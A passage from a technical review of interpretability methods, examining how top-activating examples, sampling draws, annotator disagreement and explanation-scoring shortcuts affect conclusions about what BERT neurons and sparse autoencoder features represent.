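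Wilam generates the prompts twice to measure how much a profile changes by chance. The distance between the two profiles is √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is the cosine between them, and other comparisons use this distance as their unit. The median cosine was 0.986, or a distance of about 0.17.

Because the choices are recorded, the population can be changed without running the model again. Suppose a neuron's entry is 3 for loops inside functions and 1 for loops outside them. If 80% of the loops are inside functions, the entry for the whole population is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. If only 20% are, it is 1.4. When Wilam changed the proportions of the recorded factors, the profiles moved by a median of 2.34 units, and only four of 188 moved by no more than one unit. The mix of surrounding code therefore mattered more than the particular prompts, even with the concept unchanged. The new profiles still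 resembled the old ones, with a median cosine of 0.91, so the changes were much smaller than those from switching from songs to dates.

The method has its own limitations. For eight kinds of statement, including "for" loops, the surrounding code differed between sets A and B by more than the design allowed, so that code may have caused part of the measured response. Wilam tested only one model and one programming language. The method also starts from a list of named concepts, so it can't provide new ideas about what an unfamiliar neuron responds to. People read top-activating sentences mainly to get such ideas.

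Applying it to neuron 221 would require a definition of "about a song" that software can check, a comparison set of sentences that mention songs only in passing, and a reference collection to supply the proportions. Software can identify a loop from Python's grammar, but there is no such rule for identifying sentences about songs.

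## How the choice of top-activating sentences affects the patterns

The pattern a researcher reports for a neuron may depend on how many sentences they read and which part of the activation range the sentences come from, even when the dataset is the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues read the ten highest-activating sentences, Geva and colleagues read 25, and Oba and colleagues used software to search 10,000.

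### How many sentences to read

A short list of top-activating sentences works well if a neuron responds mainly to one thing. It can fail for a direction that combines ten concepts, like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues describe, because each of the top ten sentences might express a different concept.

If each top sentence is equally likely to express any of the ten concepts, all ten sentences express different concepts only 0.04% of the time. But in about 40% of lists, no concept appears three or more times, so an annotator who uses the three-of-ten rule finds no pattern. In the other 60%, usually just one concept reaches three by luck, so the annotator records that one and misses the other nine.

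Reading more sentences reveals more of the concepts, but it also produces more chance patterns if the threshold stays at three. The table compares the two effects. Its last column is for a property that 5% of the dataset has and that is unrelated to the direction.

| Sentences read | Concepts that appear at least 3 times, on average | Random lists where the 5% property appears at least 3 times |
|---|---|---|
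| 10 | 0.7 of 10 | 1.2% |
| 25 | 4.6 of 10 | 12.7% |
| 50 | 8.9 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 10.0 of 10 | 88% |

Raising the threshold in proportion doesn't solve this. A rule of 30 in 100 would exclude nearly all chance patterns, but it would also exclude all ten concepts, since each makes up only about a tenth of the list. Comparing a concept's frequency in the list with its frequency in the whole dataset works better, but only for long lists. A concept found in 10% of the top sentences and 1% of the dataset should appear about ten times in a list of 100, compared with once by chance. In a list of ten, it should appear about once, compared with 0.1 times by chance, and one appearance is too little evidence. Oba and colleagues had enough sentences for such comparisons, but far more than anyone would read.

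A sparse autoencoder feature may not have ten top-activating sentences, because it is inactive on most texts. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so its list is always full. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 10,000 short texts from the Pile and found 258 Pythia features that were active on at least one text, but only 143 of them were active on ten or more.

### Properties that coincide at the top

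A longer list doesn't help if the sentences at the top all share the same extra properties. Suppose, as an invented example, that three properties of a question each add to a neuron's activation:

activation = 0.4 × (is about music) + 0.3 × (quotes a title) + 0.1 × (asks for a meaning)

Each bracket is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Only questions with all three properties reach an activation of 0.8. If the dataset contains 100 of them, they fill a list of either ten or 100 top-activating questions. Every question in the list then has all three properties, although asking for a meaning contributes only an eighth of the activation. An annotator might well write "asks what something means", because the repeated wording is easy to notice, and leave out music.

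Lower in the activation range, the properties appear separately. A question that is only about music has an activation of 0.4, one that only quotes a title has 0.3, and one that only asks for a meaning has 0.1. Ten sentences from the middle of the range could therefore be more informative here than 100 from the top. The highest activations tend to occur only when several properties contribute at once, so accompanying properties are hardest to separate from the main one in the top sentences.

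### The same outliers in many lists

Bolukbasi and colleagues also considered whether a few unusual sentences produced their patterns. They collected the top ten Quora questions for each of the 768 neurons, 7,680 places in all, and counted how often each question appeared. A question about the word "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons, one asking for songs like a particular Noel Gallagher song for 40, and the "Skins" question for 32.

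These three questions are also the furthest, on average, from all other questions in the dataset. The most distant 1% of questions filled 48% of the 7,680 places. The lists contained 4,551 different questions, whereas 768 random lists of ten would contain about 7,500.

Some sentences can be expected to appear in several neurons' top-ten lists because of the geometry. The squared distance between two sentences is the sum of their squared differences on all 768 neurons. A sentence that is far from nearly all others must therefore have unusual values on many neurons or very unusual values on a few, which makes it a likely candidate for several lists. Long vectors are probably not the main reason for the repetition, because the top sentences were generally the same when Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled all vectors to equal length.

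Repetition across neurons' lists weakens the evidence that a pattern is specific to one neuron. Several neurons had lists full of nested quotation marks, as neuron 221 did in Quora, and others shared movie plots or equations. The quoted titles may therefore reflect which questions lie at the edge of the Quora data more than anything specific to neuron 221. The annotators also seem to have read some of the same sentences for several directions. If so, the 80% of neuron sets with a pattern counts some clusters of outliers more than once, and the shared outliers may partly explain why random directions did as well as neurons.

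The outliers don't explain the illusion, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that it persisted after they removed the most distant 1% of questions, and then the most distant 10%. But they give no figures for how the patterns changed, and they analysed outliers only in Quora. Most of the questions in the lists appeared only once or twice, so a few outliers could not account for every pattern. Removing the sentences at the edge of the data also leaves other sentences at a new edge, where they can form their own clusters.

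### Five draws from the top 100

The top ten texts are only one possible sample of strongly activating texts. To find out how much the sample matters, van der Ben and colleagues took the 100 texts that most activated a sparse autoencoder feature and drew five random sets of ten from them. Any two sets share one text on average. The researchers then produced a separate description and scores for each set.

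They wanted to find out whether researchers can trust such scores when comparing autoencoder designs. Besides the draw, they varied the dataset, the explainer (the language model that writes the descriptions) and the wording of the descriptions. In addition to simulation and detection, they used two other scores, fuzzing and purity. For fuzzing, a model judges whether marked tokens fit the description. For purity, a model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the clearest texts also have the highest activations.

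For draws, one calculates the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) from these scores as

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W)

Here n is the number of draws, W is the variance of each feature's scores, averaged across features, and B is n times the variance of the features' average scores. An invented example with two features and two draws shows what the ICC measures.

| Case | Scores of feature A | Scores of feature B | ICC |
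|---|---|---|---|
| Same order in both draws | 0.8, then 0.6 | 0.3, then 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Order reversed | 0.8, then 0.1 | 0.3, then 0.6 | −1 |

In both cases, the average score is 0.55 in the first draw and 0.35 in the second, so the averages alone don't distinguish the cases. But in the second case, the first draw doesn't help predict which feature will score better next time. The ICC is negative when a feature's scores vary so much between draws that the features' averages are closer together than they would be if the scores were unrelated.

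The next table gives the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found, with Pythia-160M before the slash and Apertus-8B after it.

| What they varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
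| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Every value for the dataset and the draw is below 0.5, which counts as poor. Rewording a description had much less effect, except on fuzzing scores. So a simulation score depends less on the wording of a description than on which of the top 100 texts were sampled. The draw accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores and over 60% of the variation in purity scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for at most 3% of either. These shares are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination of conditions.

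### What moves the scores

The low ICCs don't all have the same cause. Detection uses a yes-or-no judgement on each of ten activating and ten inactive texts, so its scores change in steps of 0.05. In the draw experiment, the standard deviation across features was about one step. Detection's ICC is low there largely because the features' scores hardly differ, and a one-step change can move a feature past many others in the ranking.

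Simulation scores vary widely between draws. For example, Pythia feature 2208 was described in almost the same way in all five draws, as responding to algebraic equations and variables, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The table shows these scores beside the average for all features.

| Draw | Feature 2208 | Average in Pythia | Average in Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
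| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The averages rise and fall together across draws in two unrelated models. This is surprising because each average covers well over a hundred features, so the effects of independent random draws should nearly cancel out. The shared pattern suggests that each draw has something in common across features. Perhaps the same random seed picked the same positions from every feature's top 100. Whatever the reason, part of the instability comes from a shift that affects all features at once, which the ICC for draws counts as disagreement.

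Even without the shift, the scores would agree poorly across draws. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads for Pythia gives an ICC of about 0.12 with the shift removed, assuming that the same features appear in every draw. Rankings, which a common shift can't alter, were also inconsistent. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets would, at 0.82 times the chance level for Pythia and 0.97 times for Apertus.

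Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the instability of feature 2208 to the texts used for scoring, since its description barely changed. This seems right. The simulation prompt they print calls for one number per text, so a score may be a correlation over quite few numbers, which would make it noisy. Using more scoring texts should then make the scores steadier, even if the description still comes from only ten texts.

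### Near-chance overlap and similar descriptions

In the earlier comparison between the Pile and C4, van der Ben and colleagues reported that the top tens for simulation overlapped at 0.68 times the chance level for both models. Their detailed results give 0.68 for Pythia but 0.97 for Apertus, and these are averages over all pairs of datasets, so the exact figure for the Pile and C4 is uncertain. The top tens for detection overlapped more across datasets, at 4.3 and 9.2 times the chance level, or roughly two and four shared features out of ten.

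Van der Ben and colleagues turned each description into a vector and measured similarity by the cosine between vectors. The average cosine was about 0.89 between draws and 0.83 between datasets, compared with 0.95 between rewordings of one description. They conclude that researchers can't use similar descriptions as a sign that scores are stable.

Nor does a high similarity mean that a feature kept its pattern. Feature 63699 in Apertus received four descriptions:

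- headings, titles or introductory sections in the Pile
- physical properties or processes of objects in C4
- statements or beliefs attributed to someone in Wikipedia
- assembly language, including comments, in program code

The four have nothing obvious in common, yet their average similarity was 0.836, slightly above the average of 0.824 for Apertus features across datasets. The similarity between descriptions of different features would be a useful baseline. If that is also around 0.8, a value of 0.83 is not very informative.

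Feature 63699 closely resembles neuron 221. Each of its descriptions had a fairly good simulation score in its own dataset, from 0.68 to 0.82, so someone who tested only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt the description. The detection scores gave more reason for doubt, at 0.60 to 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. The change in feature 7223 in Pythia may be more harmless. Its descriptions were about bacteria and diseases in three datasets and about computer viruses in program code, and a broader concept of viruses or infection could cover all four.

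These are individual examples, and van der Ben and colleagues didn't count how often such changes occurred. Feature 2208 kept the same pattern when its score changed, while feature 63699 changed its pattern even though its score stayed about the same. Their scores for sparse autoencoder features therefore can't be used to estimate how many patterns an annotator would find in different draws for a BERT neuron.

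They recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws of examples before interpreting the scores, and reporting how many examples were used and how they were selected. Someone reading a neuron by eye can also easily compare several samples of ten sentences from the top 100, without needing a second dataset. This shows whether a pattern such as "songs" recurs or appears in only one sample. If it recurs, it isn't an accident of the first ten sentences.

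### Sampling across the activation range

All of these draws still come from sentences near the top of the neuron's activation ranking. In the Quora dataset, the top 100 questions would be 0.06% of the total, so we can learn little from even many draws about how the neuron responds to ordinary questions.

Some researchers now mix top examples with weaker ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) had a language model describe each feature from up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of its nonzero activations (four groups of equal size, from weakest to strongest). They tested the descriptions on separate articles, using up to 50 activating examples from across the quartiles and 50 random inactive ones. A harder test used inactive examples that activated a similar feature. For randomly chosen features of standard autoencoders in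 eight models, with one of the two explainer models, average scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on the first test and 0.64 to 0.71 on the harder one, where 0.5 is guessing, so the choice of inactive texts also affects how good a description looks.

The ten top examples add information even when other examples are sampled from the top quartile. Suppose a feature has 10,000 nonzero activations that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so weak activations are much more common than strong ones. The top quartile starts at 1.4, while the ten highest activations are all above roughly 6.9. Five random examples from the top quartile would include one of those ten only about 2% of the time.

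The BERT neurons can also have negative activations. A neuron's ten lowest-activating sentences are the top ten for the opposite direction, and a reader of top-activating sentences never sees them. We have no good reason to think they are less informative. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for tokens that became steadily more or less common as activation rose, and found nearly equal shares of each. In the novels, the token's frequency rose steadily in 13.4% of neuron–token pairs and fell steadily in 13.6%. A token whose frequency falls steadily is most common among the lowest-activating sentences.

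### Sharper or broader descriptions

According to van der Ben and colleagues, earlier experiments by Paulo and colleagues found that using only top-activating examples led to concise, specific descriptions that didn't capture the rest of the activation range. Random activating examples led to descriptions of more varied contexts, and examples taken evenly from across the range could make descriptions too broad. Using more examples raised the scores slightly, but possibly because the descriptions became more general rather than more accurate.

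For example, a hypothetical neuron might activate on 1,000 of 10,000 questions: strongly on 20 that quote a song title, moderately on 180 others about music, and weakly on 800 whose only common feature is that they contain a proper name. The top ten all quote song titles, so a label based on them would be "quoted songs". That label is correct for the strongest activations but covers only 2% of the questions that activate the neuron.

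If we instead take five questions from each quartile, on average about 16 of the 20 are from the weak group and four are about other music, and quoted songs are often missing. If the music questions also contain names, the obvious label is "proper names", which fits all 1,000 activating questions. But if 4,000 questions in the dataset contain a name, the neuron is inactive on three-quarters of them.

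The narrow label is better for predicting what activates the neuron most, and the broad one misses fewer activations. The most accurate description is that the neuron responds strongly to quoted songs, less to other music, and weakly to names. To see this, a reader needs examples from both the top and the rest of the activation range, shown with their activation values. Without those values, a weak example would look as important as a strong one.

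Another option is to describe each part of the range separately. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, did this for 512 neurons in an image network trained to recognise places. Following earlier work, they used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's activations into five ranges of similar values. For each range, they used a search program to look for the formula that best matched the image regions with those activations. A formula could join up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", as in "(cat and white) or dog". They measured the match by the overlap used earlier for the pet descriptions, computed here on pixels.

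With hand-labelled concepts, the average overlap fell steadily from 0.22 in the lowest activation range to 0.07 in the highest. Region size may explain some of this drop, because the lowest range probably covers much more of each image, and two large regions overlap more by chance than two small ones. Without a baseline, such as the best overlap for random regions of the same size, the drop doesn't show that strong activations are the hardest to describe, which would be the opposite of what readers of top-activating examples assume.

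In the highest activation range, the regions that matched the best formula contained only 18% of the activating area on average, so most of the strongest activations remain unexplained. This figure may not apply to sentences, because the neurons are from an image network and the formulas could use only concepts from a fixed list. Separate descriptions also depend on the chosen boundaries between ranges, and a single range can contain several unrelated kinds of input. PRISM, which samples texts by percentile, therefore also groups them by content before describing them.

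## Annotator error and disagreement

Two people can see different patterns in the same ten sentences for a neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues count annotator error as a source of the interpretability illusion, alongside the datasets and the geometry of BERT's embedding space. They suspect that some patterns come more from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination" than from the sentences.

An annotator can record a pattern that isn't there, such as "travel" when only one sentence mentions a journey, or a property that is no more common in the list than in the whole dataset. An annotator can also miss a pattern, for example by noticing that several questions are about songs but not that every one of those questions quotes a title. Finally, an annotator can describe a real pattern too broadly, as when someone writes "animals" for a neuron that activates only on pets, or too narrowly.

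If two annotators disagree about whether a list of sentences contains a pattern, one of them has seen a false pattern or missed a real one, but the disagreement doesn't show which annotator is wrong. Asking this question can't detect a label that is too broad or too narrow, because both annotators answer yes. They also count as agreeing if they have different patterns in mind, such as "songs" and "nested quotes".

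### Agreement corrected for chance

Six people annotated the lists in the BERT study, with two reading each list. They split over whether there was a pattern in 8% of the neuron lists, 18% of the random-direction lists and 38% of the lists of random sentences. These rates are hard to compare directly, because two people who nearly always answer yes will usually agree, even if they ignore the sentences. Scott's pi, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

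π = (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = p² + (1 − p)²

A is the share of lists on which the two annotators agree, and p is the share of all answers that are yes. E is the agreement expected if annotators answered yes at random with probability p. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report π, but their counts are enough to calculate it.

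| Lists | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement (A) | Expected by chance (E) | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | 73% | 0.70 |
| Random directions | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | 83% | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 56% | 0.14 |
| All | 51 | 17 | 19 | 78% | 58% | 0.48 |

For random directions, the 82% agreement is about what chance would produce, because 60 of the 66 answers were yes. On average, two people who each said yes at random 91% of the time would produce about 27.3 lists with two yeses, 0.3 with two noes and 5.5 with one of each. The actual counts were 27, 0 and 6.

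A low π doesn't mean the annotators were guessing, because even careful readers can get one if nearly every random-direction list really has a pattern. There would then be hardly any lists on which they could agree that there is no pattern.

The samples are also so small that a single list can change π considerably. If the annotators had split on one of the three neuron lists where neither found a pattern, π for neurons would fall from 0.70 to 0.50. If they had both answered no on one of the six random-direction lists they split on, π there would rise from −0.10 to 0.20. The data therefore don't establish that people read neurons more reliably than random directions. The overall value of 0.48 partly reflects the annotators' ability to tell top-activating lists from random ones.

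Disagreement also varied by dataset. Novels supplied only 12 of the 58 top-activating lists but five of the eight splits. Many labels for novels describe form or behaviour, such as "description then talking" or a person doing a small physical action, and these may be harder to agree on than a topic like chemistry.

More recent studies also find that agreement depends on the question. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 sparse autoencoder features and agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance much as π does, and the weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement. The researchers also chose one of three labels for how each feature's input and output sides relate. They agreed on only 70% of the features, but this still gives a kappa of 0.58 because chance alone would produce only about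 29% agreement. So 70% agreement can be good evidence of a shared judgement, even though 82% is no evidence when chance would produce as much.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two graduate students sorted 500 features into five categories, including semantic, syntactic and "no consistent pattern", and disagreed on 14% of them. The paper reports that they most often disagreed over whether a feature was semantic or related to prediction, and that this accounted for 8% of disagreements. But five categories can be paired in only ten ways, so the most common pair must account for at least 10% of disagreements. The 8% is probably a share of all features, which would mean this pair accounted for over half of the disagreements.

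### Generous and strict annotators

The six annotators in the BERT study also differed in how many patterns they recorded.

| Annotator | Patterns recorded | Lists read | Patterns per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 23 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 27 | 30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 27 | 33 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 30 | 52 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 23 | 40 | 0.58 |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The paper's own rates for annotators 2 and 3 are slightly lower (0.92 and 0.56), but the difference barely changes the range. Annotator 5 recorded nearly three times as many patterns per list as annotator 3.

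Part of the difference could come from which lists each annotator got, since random sentences produce fewer patterns. That can't explain annotator 5, who recorded 40 patterns in 25 lists and so must have recorded more than one in some of them. It probably doesn't explain the two strictest annotators either. If they recorded one pattern wherever they found any, and found them at the average rate for each kind of list, more than half of their lists must have been random sentences. Together they would have done about 50 of the 58 readings of random lists, leaving about 8 for the other four annotators.

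The lists in the table add up to 204, but two readers for each of the 87 lists would give only 174 readings. Patterns have their own column, so lists with several patterns probably don't explain the difference. Some of the extra readings could come from the pilot experiments, but the paper doesn't explain them.

Differences between annotators matter most when researchers compare lists. If annotator 5 reads a neuron's Quora list and annotator 3 reads its Wikipedia list, annotator 5 will probably find more patterns, whatever the neuron does.

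### How much of the 2.5 could be error

The average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron would be misleading if the neurons had one pattern each and the annotators had imagined the rest. The random lists give a rough idea of how often annotators might imagine patterns. Individual readers reported a pattern in 0 of 10 readings of random Quora lists, 8 of 18 for QNLI, 7 of 18 for Wikipedia and 4 of 12 for the novels.

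Suppose every neuron has a single real pattern in all four datasets, and readers add a false one to each list at those rates. The expected count is

1 + 0/10 + 8/18 + 7/18 + 4/12 ≈ 2.2

The count is 1.5 if the researchers included only the patterns that both readers reported, and could reach 2.8 if they included every pattern either reported. On these assumptions, false patterns could account for between a third and all of the excess over 1.

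The assumptions favor this explanation, though. One is that an annotator who has already found a strong pattern will also record a weak one as often as an annotator who has found nothing. Another is that every pattern in a random list is imaginary, but Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns to topics that are common in the datasets. For example, three random sentences about wars do share a topic, even if it has nothing to do with any neuron.

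The sentences and labels are better evidence than the total. In Quora, neither reader found a pattern in any of the five random lists, but both found one in 13 of the 15 top-activating lists, so false patterns are a poor explanation for the Quora results. If neurons kept these patterns across datasets, the Quora labels should reappear for the novels, but most don't. Quotation, relationships and the military appear in both sets of labels, but annotators wrote "tech support", "Indian cities" and "cosmology" only for Quora, and "fantasy travel" and "body parts" only for the novels. These labels also cover lists that don't come from neurons, so they don't give a rate for neurons alone. But the three lists for neuron 221 show directly that one neuron's patterns can differ between datasets, because the song titles in the Quora questions and the dates in the Wikipedia passages are there however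 annotators label them.

Missed patterns can raise or lower the number of patterns counted for a neuron. If the neuron's lists really differ between datasets, overlooking a pattern lowers the count. But if the Quora and Wikipedia lists both contain music and quoted titles, and one annotator writes "music" while the other writes "quotations", the neuron is counted as having two patterns even though both lists contain the same ones. Grouping labels by meaning doesn't correct this, because music and quotations are different things. A better check is to compare each label recorded for a neuron with its lists from the other datasets and mark which sentences fit. This takes little time because each list has only ten sentences.

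### When a language model names the pattern

A language model used as an explainer can read thousands of lists under the same instructions, which removes the differences between six people's habits but not the errors. Feldhus and Kopf report that descriptions are often too broad and depend heavily on the prompt and the model that writes them. They also recommend studying the explainers, which might favour simple categories such as city names and miss grammatical relations.

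Explainers may be especially prone to seeing false patterns, because their prompt often assumes that there is something to find. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five language models short series of numbers and asked them to explain the regularity in each series in one sentence. All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. For 100 series of random numbers, an answer counted as correct only if it gave a rule that fitted or said that the series was random. On average, 27% of these answers were correct, ranging from 0% for Llama 3.3 to 52% for o3.

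The test used number series rather than sentences, and o3, one of the five models tested, graded all the answers, including its own. The result is still relevant because a false rule for five numbers is easier to detect than a false theme in ten sentences. If models assert rules that don't fit the numbers, they will probably also find themes in unrelated sentences, where almost nothing contradicts a vague description. The wording of the request may be partly responsible, since "explain the regularity" implies that there is one. The GPT-4 prompt in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* at least includes a category for features without a consistent pattern, although it still calls for a description.

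### Why explanations fail

A bad description can mean that the explainer overlooked a pattern or that there was none to find. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built an interface for telling these cases apart and tried it on 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from the model Gemma-2-9b. Each feature came with 20 activating texts, five from each quarter of its activation range, and with descriptions by three explainers. Each description had scores for detection, fuzzing and how close its wording was to the activating texts.

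Three experts each spent about two hours with the interface. They first looked for pairs of features that divided one concept arbitrarily, then judged whether the remaining descriptions fitted, and finally gave a reason for each failure. Each expert assigned final labels by hand to only about a hundred features, and a classifier trained on that expert's labels did the rest.

| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
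|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy: no coherent pattern in the texts | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Explainers missed a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explainers missed a topic or context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| One concept divided arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these totals, most failures are false patterns, because the explainers wrote descriptions for noisy features too. The figures for missed patterns are much less reliable. The first expert's 70 features come from three hand labels and the second expert's 1,187 from six. Kim and colleagues tested the labels against a reference set of 233 features that one author had labelled with the help of a language model. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each diagnosis and weights all diagnoses equally. The hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's labels scored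 only 0.23 to 0.29. Noisy features are still the main problem in the hand labels alone, which include 61 noisy diagnoses and 20 missed patterns.

Some of the "noisy" features may have several patterns instead of none. Someone looking for one coherent pattern in 20 texts could easily mistake a mixture of three patterns for noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features might need their own category.

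When the procedure relied on automatic scores alone, it identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. Experts identified 67% to 87%, but they also rejected more good descriptions than the score-only procedure did. Agreement between experts who labelled the same features had a kappa between 0.48 and 0.66. They differed mainly over how strictly to separate noisy features from well-explained ones.

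Combining the three experts' labels raised macro-F1 from about 0.4 for each expert to 0.62, mostly by replacing the classifier's guesses with hand labels. Every feature in the reference set had a hand label from at least one expert, so all the guesses could be replaced. This produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, compared with nine from majority votes. Kim and colleagues recommend using several experts, but the combined score is no higher than that of the experts' own hand labels, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a vote corrects individual errors.

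The sessions also showed how a suggested description can mislead a reader. One expert read the explainers' summary of a feature, "missing", then searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. The expert later found the pattern in phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two other labels in this way. The two experts who formed their own idea from the texts first had no such reversals, though three people are too few to show that the order was the cause.

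### High scores without reading the description

Scoring should reveal explainers' mistakes. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested whether scores measure the description at all. The main data were 1,001 runs of fuzzing (the test with marked tokens) for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public site that stores feature descriptions and their scores.

Neuronpedia had cut most of the activating texts to 17 tokens, with the strongest activation in the middle. The marks on activating texts therefore nearly always included the ninth token, while those on inactive texts almost never did. Chen wrote a rule that classifies a text as activating whenever its ninth token is marked, without using the description or the words. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and on inactive texts, was 0.979. The language models given the descriptions scored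 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code the site probably used. If the marks on inactive texts were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the models. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of where they were, scored 0.969. Inactive texts had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for active texts.

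Chen also derives a limit for rules of this kind:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + D)

D measures how differently the marks are distributed in activating and inactive texts. For a rule that checks one position, D is the difference between the share of activating texts with a mark there and the share of inactive texts with one. For example, if 90% of activating texts and 10% of inactive texts had a mark in the middle, D would be 0.8, and a rule that checks the middle could classify 90% of texts correctly. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, D is 0 and no rule based on them can beat guessing. Chen proposes marking inactive texts this way but hasn't yet built such a test.

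OpenAI's simulation scores for GPT-2 XL neurons have a similar weakness. The published files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. A rule that predicts activation throughout those five texts and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. This suggests only that a rule using no description of the neuron can score higher than GPT-4 did. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it never saw the order of the texts.

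It is less clear whether the shortcuts have led to wrong conclusions. The stored fuzzing data contain only 16 texts per scoring model where the middle mark points to the wrong answer, and the models rarely gave that answer. Chen also had a commercial model, Jev, predict activations for 49 features on both the centred texts and ordinary web text cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 on the centred texts to 0.331 on the web text, but the features ranked in much the same order (rank correlation 0.73). The two sets also differed in text length and in the share of inactive examples, so the drop isn't due to centring alone.

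On the ordinary text, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when it received another feature's description, so the higher score must depend on what the descriptions contain. This control is useful for any score, because a model that relies on the layout of the test will do just as well with the wrong description.

### Which checks catch which errors

The annotators in the BERT study didn't know which lists were random, so they couldn't read a pattern into a list just because they knew it was supposed to have one. The random lists therefore measure how often people find patterns in random sentences. Researchers could test an explainer the same way by mixing random lists with the real ones and explicitly allowing the answer "no pattern". The explainer's rate of false patterns would be the share of random lists for which it still described a pattern.

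Finding patterns that one reader missed requires another reader or several explainer models. Kim and colleagues note that agreement between explainers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may share biases. Human readers are expensive, and Feldhus and Kopf observe that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of a large study of image neurons from $108,000 to $720 by carefully choosing which images to show and combining ratings statistically. But its raters judged existing descriptions, which is easier than finding a pattern unaided.

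To find out whether a label is too specific or too broad, someone has to use it to predict activations on new texts. In *C²R* (2026), people described a neuron in one short sentence and were told to be neither too specific nor too broad. They then read 15 more texts and used their own description to decide whether the neuron should activate on each. How much such a test can detect depends on the choice of texts. One of the experts in Kim and colleagues' study found a feature that activates on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates a separate feature. A description that mentions only the prefix would pass a test on random inactive texts but fail one that included "state".

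## Describing one neuron by several patterns

Most explainers write one description per neuron. If the neuron has several patterns, that description has to leave some out or be broad enough to cover them all, so some newer methods write several descriptions. But learning several concepts is only one of three reasons a neuron can show several patterns.

### Three readings of several patterns

A neuron may show several patterns because it responds to several concepts that people see as unrelated, which makes it polysemantic. It may instead respond to one concept that is broader than any of the patterns, or that people have no word for, so that each pattern shows only part of it. Or the patterns may come from the texts and the method, for instance when a local concept happens to fill the top of the list or an explainer finds a theme in unrelated sentences.

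The lists of top-activating sentences can look the same in all three cases, so telling the cases apart requires new texts that weren't used to find the patterns.

| Reading | New texts with exactly one of the patterns | New texts with none of the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Several concepts | High activation, whichever pattern it is | Low activation |
| One broader concept | High activation if they have the broader property | High activation if they have the broader property |
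| Texts or method | No higher than for similar texts without the pattern | No clear prediction |

Feature 7223 in Pythia, with its descriptions about diseases and computer viruses, would suit such a test. A text about a rumour spreading through a village should activate it if it responds to anything that spreads from one host to the next, but not if it responds to those two concepts separately. If the description about computer viruses only reflects what the program code happened to be about, new texts about such viruses shouldn't activate it more than other texts about software.

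In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition for calling a neuron polysemantic. The neuron must activate strongly on inputs with each of two distinct concepts, and changing those activations must affect the model's behaviour in ways related to both. The second requirement is hard to apply to neuron 221, because BERT's original training used the final CLS vector only to help judge whether one passage followed another.

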